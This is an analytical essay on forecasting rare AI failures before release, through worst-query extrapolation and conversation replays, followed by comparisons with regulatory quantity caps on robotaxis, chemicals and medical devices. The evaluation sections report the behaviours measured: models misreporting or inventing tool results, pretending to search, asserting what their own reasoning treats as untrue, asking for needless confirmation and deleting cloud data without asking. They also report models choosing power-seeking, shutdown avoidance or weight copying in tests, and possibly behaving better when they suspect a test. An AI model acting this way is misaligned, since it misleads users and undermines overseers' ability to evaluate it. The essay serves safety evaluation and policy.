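In this example, a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures, but a million queries would almost certainly produce one. Someone who repeated the worst of 100,000 queries 50 times would have about a 94% chance of causing a failure. Half of the expected failures come from queries rarer than one in 40,000. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2.5% chance of containing one of these, so testers have to extrapolate to forecast failures from such rare queries.

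### The accuracy of the extrapolations

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude that does not refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 different queries for each question. The team dropped any query that already contained the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. They put the rest to two Claude models and the two base models they were made from. They then split the queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets. From a small set, they forecast the value for the worst query in each large set, and they compared this forecast with the measured value.

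With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the main test of worst-query risk, which included forecasts from as few as 100 queries, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 20 could then mean a true value anywhere from one in 200 to one in two. The average error corresponded to a factor of about 50, although many of the probabilities were so small that an error of this size made little practical difference.

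For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. Forecasts from a line through the ten highest scores were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve relies on typical queries, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones. The gap was widest for behavior frequency, where the line was off by a factor of about six or seven and the bell curve by a factor of thousands. For aggregate risk, with up to 500,000 deployment queries, the errors corresponded to factors of about 20 for the line and 300 for the bell curve.

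Because the exact-sentence shortcut is artificial, the team also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. The cases that most concern a reviewer are those in which no query in the small test reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 but one in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of such cases. On average, forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of three when assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst in the test.

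Another experiment involved no attackers. Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular product, such as a medical or sales assistant. For each prompt, the team measured how Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. When the team averaged over random groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

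### From thousands of queries to billions

The deployment sets were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, since the line only has to run somewhat further on a logarithmic plot. But the slope comes from ten points, and small errors in it affect the forecast more the further the line is extended. In the example above, if the probability at 1,000 queries is right but the slope is −3 or −5 instead of −4, the forecast for 100,000 queries becomes 0.14 or 0.025 instead of 0.05. The published method gives no margin of error, which a reviewer would need before relying on the forecast.

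The method also assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries. Attackers share and improve successful prompts, so next month's worst query may use an approach that nobody tried before release. The team recognises this but did not test for it. It suggests also tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and using it to forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk. A developer that did so would be basing a safety decision directly on usage volume, with evidence from real users.

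More recent work has made parts of the method more efficient or more accurate, but it has not settled whether the forecasts hold at deployment scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) efficiently estimates the risk of individual queries and uses the results to predict the worst case among held-out queries. It used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, and its deployment set was little more than twice the size of its test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a model so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of its worst result on a large set. This could make forecasts more reliable, but it would not necessarily make failures less frequent.

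### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Extrapolation requires a tester to choose the harmful behavior in advance and write queries that might cause it. Williams and colleagues instead picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information. They kept each conversation up to that message and had the new model write the next reply. A separate model graded the replies for unwanted behavior, and the share of bad replies became the forecast. After the release, the team graded real replies in the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

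The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content OpenAI does not allow, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern misleading conduct, such as inventing the results of a search. Failure rates are per model reply, which the paper calls an assistant turn, and a conversation may contain many replies.

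In most safety tests, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better. Replays reduce this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of traditional tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

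The strongest evidence should come from GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team registered its forecasts before looking at the results. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved its replay system and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

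Williams and colleagues first compared the replays with difficult prompts that OpenAI already uses for its safety reports. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%).

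Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the percentages overstate the gap between the two methods. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. None of the models gave a bad answer in that category of the test, so the prompts could not indicate the direction of change. Without that category, the replays were right in nine cases out of ten and the prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 changes belong to GPT-5.4, of which the replays predicted all four and the prompts two.

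Predicting the size of a failure rate proved harder. The simplest forecast assumes that the new model will fail as often as the old one, and across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 the replays were no better overall than this assumption (p = 0.66). They came closer to the real rate in 11 categories and did worse in nine. They came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine stable ones. Simulation therefore mostly helps when the new model behaves differently from the old one, which a reviewer can't know beforehand.

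The table converts some of the results into failures per 10 million replies.

| Failure | If GPT-5.2's rate had continued | Forecast from replays | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 6,500 | 19,820 | 20,680 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 4,500 | 2,260 | 1,760 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 2,500 | 1,590 | 1,590 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 1,260 | 1,060 | 3,210 |
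| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1,100 | 170 | 3,520 |
| Stating something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 26,770 | 12,720 | 32,230 |

The first row is the method's best result, because the failure became three times as common and the replays predicted its new rate almost exactly. The largest relative miss was the calculator trick, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an observed rate of 35.2, 21 times higher. In 10 million replies, that is 3,520 cases instead of the 170 forecast. The old model's rate, about a third of the true number, would have been a better forecast. In absolute terms, the last row was a bigger miss, with about 19,500 more cases than forecast, though OpenAI later described its grader for this category as less precise than the others.

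Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to the replay system. They suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software that serves real users. They estimate that the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5 with a perfect imitation of the live service. They have since changed the software, which may remove some of these errors. With the original software, the forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

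Mistakes in the analysis also affected the results. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the replays look better than they were. It also corrected its calculation for the difficult prompts, which made that method perform better. After both corrections, the replays still gave better estimates than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team says this result no longer counts as confirmatory. The team published every version of the analysis, so outsiders can see how fragile such a comparison is.

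### Failures that replays cannot find

A replay can only find failures that occur in the conversations it replays. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A service that answers 100 million messages a day could have 500 such failures daily that the forecast would miss. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that the replay method loses resolution as events become rarer, and lists several newer techniques for rare events.

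One of these techniques, which Williams and colleagues suggest as future work, is to replay conversations that are more likely to cause trouble and then correct for having chosen them. It would still miss a failure that depends on a feature the old model didn't have, because no old conversation would include that feature.

The replays can turn up kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed in advance, which the extrapolation method cannot do. The team searched the GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. This result assumes that the search catches any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this assumption is one case, in which the same search would have found the calculator trick before GPT-5.1 was released with it.

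### The traffic left out

The forecasts apply only to users who resemble those in the sample. The team excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees and any conversation with an attached file. It also excluded users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample therefore omits most business and agent use, even though API traffic has grown much faster than the number of ChatGPT users.

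In the sample, the failure rate for the typical category varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. The team suspects that replaying only the most recent conversations would give better forecasts. It also warns that its results for successive chat models do not show what would happen after a large jump in what a model can do. This is a serious limitation for a review that considers volume, because a more capable model often attracts people with new kinds of tasks, so use may grow at the same time as people's requests change.

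Agents are also hard to test because their tools act on real systems. A tester who replays an agent's job cannot safely give an unreleased model access to those systems, since it might delete or leak the data that the test should protect. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using the original record, a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending of the same job and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

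That experiment, which used about 120,000 coding jobs by OpenAI's own employees, suggests that replays can work for coding agents when the tester has the files. OpenAI would find it harder to reconstruct a customer's private systems. No published test has yet compared a forecast of customers' agent use with what happened after release.

### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI has included replay forecasts in the system cards, or safety reports, of four models this year. In the first, a pilot in March, it replayed GPT-5.2 conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated in April that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before any other safeguard acted on them. The card described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

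By July, OpenAI had more confidence in the method. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models and the only one that OpenAI replayed for the card. To check the replay system, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations and compared the new replies with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misleading conduct. This tests how well the replay imitates the live service, but not whether GPT-5.6 users would behave like GPT-5.5 users.

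The same card contains the clearest case of a forecast informing a judgement about a release. The replays predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI concluded that the rate remained low and that the model's overall risk had not materially changed, but it gave no expected number of such replies. Before other safeguards, the increase would be 20,000 replies a day if the model answered 100 million messages daily, or 200 if it answered a million. OpenAI also tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without adjusting for the number of categories, so about one in ten would appear to change by chance.

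The main promise of the method is that anyone can later compare the forecast with the outcome. OpenAI did not provide this comparison for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its replay system so much that it considered a fair comparison between its April forecasts and the real rates infeasible. It said it would make such comparisons a priority for future cards. A regulator that relied on these forecasts would need to require the developer to keep the old system running until the check was complete.

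For coding agents, the GPT-5.6 replays predicted that serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees. This is useful evidence for the method, although OpenAI published no exact comparison in the text of the card.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported replays of 54,218 of employees' coding jobs. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI repeated the result among the launch's main safety points. But Astra's written reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of the jobs, compared with 0.76% in the original records, so it may have behaved better than it would in real work. When OpenAI removed every job in which either model had voiced this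 suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, the card also reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than earlier models do, so it could suspect a test without writing it down.

Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which covers acts that form part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 jobs rules out only rates above about one in 18,000. At a million jobs a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean about 55 cases daily. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of what customers will experience.

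### Using the forecasts in a release decision

A reviewer with a replay forecast can compare a new model with the one it replaces and ask the developer to explain any category that looks worse. Multiplying the forecast failure rate by the expected volume gives an expected number of failures, which includes the errors in both forecasts. Suppose the forecasts are 100 million replies a day and 10 failures per 100,000 replies, or 10,000 failures a day. If use turns out three times as high and the rate 1.5 times as high, there will be 45,000 failures a day. Most of the error here comes from the volume forecast, so a better simulation alone would not help much.

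Replaying ordinary conversations does little to forecast a specific catastrophic misuse, so a reviewer would do better to extrapolate from queries that try to cause it. The extrapolation can justify stronger safeguards if the line climbs steeply as the number of queries grows. It can also help a developer choose between two versions of a safeguard, because a shift in the whole line may show up long before either version fails a test. It can't show that no query among billions will succeed.

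The team measured GPT-5.4's real failure rates from the seventh to the twenty-first day after its release. A regulator could require the same measurement as a condition of release and compare it with the forecast within a month. For the calculator trick, it would have found that the true rate was 21 times the forecast. This would not help with harms that need to happen only once to be serious, but it would catch errors in the forecast of common failures while the number of users was still growing.

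At present only the developer can run the most accurate version of either method. Replays need private conversations, and extrapolation needs either the model's internal probabilities or a very large number of answers. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and the replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of cases. A government laboratory could use such replays as a rough check on a developer's forecast. To check forecasts for coding agents, it would first need a similar public collection, since WildChat contains only chats.

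## Robot cars, chemicals and medical devices: approvals that fix a quantity

No American, European or Chinese review of an AI model caps how much people may use it. Regulators of cars, chemicals and medical devices do sometimes fix a quantity, such as a limit on how much a company can sell or a level of production at which it must supply more evidence. Robot cars are the closest comparison, because the AI system is inside an object that officials can count.

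### The exemption for 2,500 cars a year

New cars in the United States must meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. A robot car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors fails several of them however well it drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can grant a temporary exemption under a regulation called Part 555. The underlying statute, in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, requires the exemption to serve the public interest. A maker that argues its car is as safe overall as one that meets the standards can get an exemption for at most two years, and for "not more than 2,500 vehicles to be sold" in any 12 months.

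Under the regulation as of July 17, 2026, reproduced in the eCFR's *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, each such applicant must still declare that it will stay within 2,500 vehicles. An applicant for renewal must report how many exempted cars it has sold, and every exempted car must carry a label listing the standards it does not meet. In its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026), NHTSA also tells applicants to state how many vehicles they want to build. It applies the limit to leasing and commercial operation as well as sales, so the limit also covers robotaxi companies, which usually keep their cars.

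The statute also lets a maker in financial hardship get a three-year exemption, but only if it built no more than 10,000 vehicles of all kinds in its latest production year. A separate exemption lets a small maker of replica classic cars build up to 325 a year.

Few companies have used Part 555 for robot cars. Cruise, a former General Motors subsidiary, applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one, according to Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*. CBT News' *DOT fast tracks AV exemption review process* reports that only one company had received an exemption for an autonomous vehicle before 2026. In a June 2025 announcement, NHTSA agreed that critics were right to complain about reviews that took years.

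Zoox, which Amazon owns, had more success with its pod, which has two facing benches and no manual controls. It applied in September 2025, and the application drew more than a hundred public comments, with disability groups mostly in favour and unions against (Covington, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026). The grant covers parts of eight standards and runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, or 5,000 in total according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

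The number is only one condition. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the others, including trained remote assistants at all times, no driving in bad weather, monthly reports on events such as lane departures, and a way to order every vehicle to stop. NHTSA put the detailed terms into "operational authorizations", which it can widen or withdraw without reopening the exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that one fixed set of terms suits these vehicles badly because a service may start in a small area at low speed and later operate quite differently.

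### What the limit does for safety

Suppose each car drives 50,000 miles a year, which is plausible for a busy taxi, and there are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2024. The allowance applies to each year's new cars, so the fleet can grow well beyond it.

| Cars on the road | Miles a year | Deaths a year at the human rate | Extra deaths if the cars are 20% worse |
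|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (one year's allowance) | 125 million | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 (two years' allowance) | 250 million | 3 | 0.6 |
| 90,000 (one year under a 2026 bill) | 4.5 billion | 54 | 10.8 |
| 450,000 (five years under the same bill) | 22.5 billion | 270 | 54 |

The deaths in the third column would probably happen with human drivers too, so they should not be attributed to the exemption. If the regulator is right that the exempted car is at least as safe, the exemption causes no extra deaths. The limit matters if the regulator is wrong. The national rate also includes motorcycles and fast rural roads, so a city taxi should have a rate below 1.2.

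A small fleet also produces evidence slowly. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than the human average. A fleet of 2,500 would take two years to drive that far, the full length of the exemption, while a fleet of 90,000 would take 20 days.

The larger fleet could do more harm before officials respond, even though both fleets would expose people to the same number of miles for the same evidence. Officials need time to read reports, investigate a crash and order a change, and that time does not shrink as the fleet grows. If they take six months, cars that are 20% worse than human drivers would cause 0.15 extra deaths in the small fleet and 5.4 in the large one. A small fleet also limits how many cars share a software fault.

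In practice, regulators rely on data about injuries and near misses, which are far more common than deaths. Monthly reports under an exemption can reveal a problem long before fatality statistics do.

### Bills to raise the limit, and ways around it

The 90,000 figure comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Brett Guthrie introduced on February 5. Section 8 would have raised the limit from 2,500 cars to 90,000, extended exemptions to as long as five years, and treated a complete application as approved if the government had not decided within a year. An overworked agency could therefore have let 90,000 cars onto the road by missing a deadline.

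The exemptions section no longer appears in the table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated May 19. The committee passed the bill without any major provision on self-driving, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). A separate proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set national safety rules and let makers leave out manual controls. A House panel advanced it in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), but by June the full committee had not agreed on it. Baker Donelson describes the efforts in Congress as apparently stalled, so the statutory limit remains 2,500.

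NHTSA can make the limit irrelevant without Congress. The limit doesn't apply to cars that meet every standard, and the agency is rewriting the standards so that cars without manual controls can pass. Of the eight standards in the Zoox exemption, it has proposed changes to those on defrosting, wipers and brakes, according to Covington, and on lighting, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

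Waymo has never needed an exemption for its modified Jaguars because they keep the ordinary controls. The federal limit therefore restricts cars with unusual equipment, regardless of how good their driving software is. Thresholds based on training compute have a similar weakness for AI models.

The NHTSA rule of July 31 also loosens the process by letting an exemption cover vehicles that the maker built before receiving it. A company can now build up stock while it waits, although the yearly limit on sales still applies.

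### Fleet permits in cities and states

Even with a federal exemption, Zoox needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission to run a taxi service there, as Levin reports. These agencies have set fleet sizes company by company. In 2022 the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in up to 30 cars, at night and in part of San Francisco. In August 2023, after a series of crashes, the motor vehicle department had Cruise halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. That October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

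California's approach lets officials reduce a fleet within days of a crash, which a nationwide yearly sales limit cannot do. It also accounts for the time of day, because the same number of cars gets in the way of more people at noon than at midnight. In China, Guangzhou's Nansha district set a limit of 100 vehicles in the taxi licence it gave the robotaxi company Pony.ai in 2022.

A bill in Washington, DC would cap the number of robotaxis by law. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes the version that Councilmember Charles Allen published in November, which would allow 200 vehicles per operator and 800 in the city. An earlier draft let the transport department raise the cap after approving an operator's expansion plan, but under the new text any increase needs another law. This gives residents certainty about the size of the fleet, but the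 department could not adjust the cap in response to safety evidence from the first 800 cars.

Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and maintenance might keep a third of a fleet off the road, which would leave about 130 of an operator's 200 cars in service. The bill also charges operators 7.5 cents a mile, so the city would learn how far the cars drive. If all 800 cars covered 50,000 miles a year, they would drive 40 million miles and their operators would pay $3 million. At the death rate for human drivers, that mileage would result in about one death every two years.

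The DC bill would also let officials set how many cars one remote operator may look after. A federal trucking bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would have a committee recommend a similar limit for driverless trucks, according to Peters and colleagues. Such a limit ties the size of a fleet to the number of people available to deal with its problems, so a company has to hire before it can expand. No similar limit protected the software maintainers who received thousands of AI-written vulnerability reports in 2026.

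### Chemicals: forecasts, ceilings and tonnage bands

Chemical regulators have considered production volume in their reviews for decades. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The notice must include the largest amount the company expects to make in its first year, and in any 12 months of the first three years. Officials use these figures to estimate how much of the chemical will reach workers, air and water.

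The EPA must issue an order restricting a new chemical if the company will produce it in substantial quantities and people may have substantial exposure to it, even if there is little evidence that it is toxic. The agency has traditionally used 100,000 kilograms a year as a guide to what counts as substantial production.

The forecast is not binding. Once production starts and the EPA adds the chemical to its inventory, the company can make ten times the forecast amount, and competitors can make the chemical too, unless an order or a rule prevents them. A company that expects an easier review for a small quantity therefore has a reason to forecast a low number.

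The low-volume exemption removes that temptation. A company that stays at or below 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a shorter, 30-day review, and must then stay within that limit. It may commit to a lower figure, which then becomes its legal limit. When a second company applies to make the same chemical, the EPA can consider the combined exposure from both. In December 2024 the agency excluded PFAS, the "forever chemicals", from the exemption. PFAS hardly break down, so even small yearly amounts build up in the environment.

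For chemicals above the ceiling, an EPA order can require test results before total production passes a set amount. Suppose an order requires a 90-day animal study before production passes 200,000 kilograms. A company making 50,000 kilograms a year has four years to pay for the study out of sales. A company that starts at 50,000 and doubles its output every year reaches the limit early in its third year. Either company must stop production at the limit if it has not submitted the results. The EPA can extend the limit to other manufacturers through a separate rule, to keep a competitor from taking over the production. China's companion-chatbot rules, by contrast, let a service keep growing during its assessment.

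There is little evidence on how accurate the forecasts are. The EPA does not seem to have published a systematic comparison of forecast and actual production, though it would have some of the data, because sites that make more than 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kilograms) of a chemical in a year generally have to report their output every four years. Roughly half of the chemicals that companies notify never go into production, so for many the correct forecast would have been zero. Binding ceilings and test triggers avoid much of this problem because they depend on actual production rather than forecasts.

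The EU's REACH regulation requires each company to register a substance once it makes or imports one tonne of it a year, and to provide more evidence as the quantity grows. For most purposes, the regulation therefore doesn't need a forecast.

| Tonnes a year per company | What the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Basic properties and short tests, such as skin irritation and toxicity to water fleas |
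| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study, and an assessment of how people can use the substance safely |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study and tests for harm to unborn offspring |
| Over 1,000 | Further reproductive studies, and sometimes a cancer study |

A company that moves into a higher band must tell the European Chemicals Agency what further information it needs. For the expensive animal studies in the top two bands, it must first propose the tests and wait for the agency's decision. Requiring less information in the lower bands spares small producers testing bills that could exceed their sales, and it avoids animal tests on substances that few people will encounter.

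The bands apply to each company separately. If 20 companies each import nine tonnes, Europeans are exposed to 180 tonnes, but every importer stays in the lowest band. China's user threshold for companion apps has the same gap. Tonnage also doesn't measure danger, since a kilogram of one substance can do more harm than a thousand tonnes of another. REACH therefore has a separate authorisation process, with no minimum tonnage, for substances of very high concern, including some that cause cancer.

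### Medical devices for rare conditions

American law ties one type of medical device approval to the number of patients. A company can apply for a humanitarian device exemption if its device treats or diagnoses a condition that affects no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. In 2016 Congress raised this limit from 4,000. The company must show that the device poses no unreasonable risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk. It does not have to prove effectiveness in the usual way, because there may be too few patients for a proper trial.

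For a diagnostic device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts all the patients who would be tested, not only those who have the condition. An AI program that read a million scans a year to find 3,000 people with a rare tumour would not qualify. Counting everyone tested is sensible because they are all exposed to the device's mistakes.

The 8,000 limit determines which devices can enter this route but does not directly cap sales. Companies may profit from some of these devices, mainly those for children, but only up to the number of units the FDA calculates 8,000 patients would need in a year. If each patient needed two, that number would be 16,000. A company that passes it can keep supplying patients but may not profit from further sales that year.

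Most AI medical devices go through ordinary FDA clearance, which does not fix a quantity. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, largely programs that read medical images. Most makers show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The application includes test results for a stated use but has no field for the expected number of patients. A program that misses 5% of the strokes it should flag gets the same review whether hospitals use it on 2,000 stroke patients a year or 200,000, although it would miss 100 strokes in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

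This is less careless than it sounds, because the patients might have fared worse without the device and a doctor normally reads the scan as well. After clearance, the FDA can also act on expected use by ordering a maker to study a device that it expects many children to use. But a maker doesn't need another review just because its AI program has spread from ten hospitals to a thousand.

### What makes a quantity limit workable

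These limits depend on a unit that officials can count, a company that is responsible for the total, and some connection between the quantity and the number of people exposed.

| | What officials can count | Who answers for the total | How well quantity tracks exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cars | Vehicles with identification numbers and labels | The maker or fleet operator | Well, since a car can drive only so far in a year |
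| New chemicals | Kilograms | Each maker or importer | Roughly, depending on use and toxicity |
| Devices for rare conditions | Patients a year | The company holding the exemption | Well |
| AI models on a company's servers | Requests, tokens or agents at once | The developer, and any cloud companies that resell the model | Poorly for users, better for requests of one kind |
| Open weights | Copies on sites that track downloads | Nobody, once others have copies | Unknown |

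A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count use more precisely than a chemical plant can weigh its output, but the count is hard for a regulator to check. A police officer can read the label on an exempted car, and an inspector can compare a factory's purchases with its sales, but the only evidence of a token is in the company's records. A regulator would need access to logs or bills, from resellers as well as the developer.

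The number of customer accounts is also a weaker measure of exposure than the number of cars. Car-miles are similar to one another, but a request to a model can be anything from a recipe question to step 150 of an agent's search for security flaws. A car can also travel only so far in a year. At 30 miles an hour without stopping, it covers about 263,000 miles, so 2,500 cars cannot exceed 660 million miles. An account's use has no comparable limit unless the developer sets one. The closest equivalent to the number of cars is the number of agents running at once, because each agent can do only so much in an hour.

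Limits on cars and chemicals also rest on the assumption that half the quantity does roughly half the damage. That assumption fails for harms that follow from a single misuse. Regulators of the most hazardous chemicals have likewise dropped the minimum tonnage.

Open weights have neither a unit to count nor a company responsible for their use. If competitors learn to make a company's chemical, the EPA can still impose rules on them because each needs a plant and raw materials. Someone with a copy of a model file needs only a computer to run it, and can make more copies for almost nothing.

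## Ways to cap the use of an AI model

AI developers already limit how much customers can use their models, mainly to ration scarce computing power. A government that wanted to cap a model's use could limit each account's use, cap total use, or require the model to be released in stages with a new review at each one. As a first step, it could require developers to report how much people use their models. Most of the technology for these measures already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered customers in May 2026 and found that all four measure the tokens in every request and enforce quotas.

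### Rate limits for each account

A rate limit sets the maximum number of requests or tokens that one customer can send in a minute, a day or a week. The provider's servers track each customer's use and reject requests that exceed the limit. When Ansari looked, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its fourth tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. Customers generally move up a tier by spending more. A company qualifies for the highest of OpenAI's six tiers by paying $1,000, so OpenAI learns little about what the company will do with the model.

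Limits also differ between models. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for the Fable 5 models. Suppose again that an agent's search for flaws in one repository takes 200 requests, 9 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. If all the input counts towards the limit, the input token limit allows one account 80 searches a day. Those searches use only 16,000 of the 5.8 million requests allowed a day, so a limit on requests alone would hardly restrict agents. Under the token limit, a bank with 1,000 repositories would need twelve and a half days to scan them all from one account. A list of approved organisations would not limit how much the bank scans.

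Developers set these limits for their own reasons and can change them at will. Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* quotes the company's complaints about customers who shared accounts, resold access or ran Claude around the clock. Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced a 25% increase in the weekly limits for its coding agent, according to *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026). A regulator that had relied on the old limits when approving a release would need to require the developer to ask before raising them.

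Customers can get around a limit by opening several accounts. Providers authenticate each account, but Ansari notes that this falls short of the identity checks that financial regulators require. Buying through a second company may also bring a second allowance. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, customers who subscribe to Anthropic's platform through Amazon's cloud start on Anthropic's lowest tier, with limits for each workspace. A successor model can add a further allowance. Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 separate limits of 2 million input tokens a minute, so a customer who uses both can send 4 million. A combined limit, like the one the AWS page lists for older Opus models, would prevent this, but no such remedy exists for open weights.

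### A ceiling on total requests or compute

A total ceiling would limit everyone's combined use of a model. The developer could add up use across its own accounts, but if cloud companies resell the model, someone would have to include their figures too. No government appears to have set such a ceiling for an AI model in 2025 or 2026. Developers do something similar when capacity runs short, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it limited the fast version of GPT-5.6 to selected customers.

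A ceiling on requests would ignore how much requests differ in size. A ceiling on computing power would avoid this problem but has another, because a model can perform better if it spends more computing power on each answer, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His rule of thumb is that ten times more compute per answer improves a model about as much as five times more compute in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, could therefore perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute per answer.

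If a developer with a fixed number of chips uses 100 times as much compute for each answer, it can serve only 1% as many tasks. But a cap on total compute doesn't control how customers divide it. The compute for a million ordinary requests could instead run ten requests that each use 100,000 times as much, and those ten might be the dangerous ones. A regulator would therefore also need to limit compute per request. Ord adds that many methods of using extra compute stop helping beyond some point, though developers were quickly pushing that point further out. He also warns that a threshold that counted inference would be harder to administer because it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

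Ord's formula for a model's lifetime compute shows how a ceiling might work in practice. Leaving out the later stages of training, it is roughly

C ≈ N × D + d × N × I

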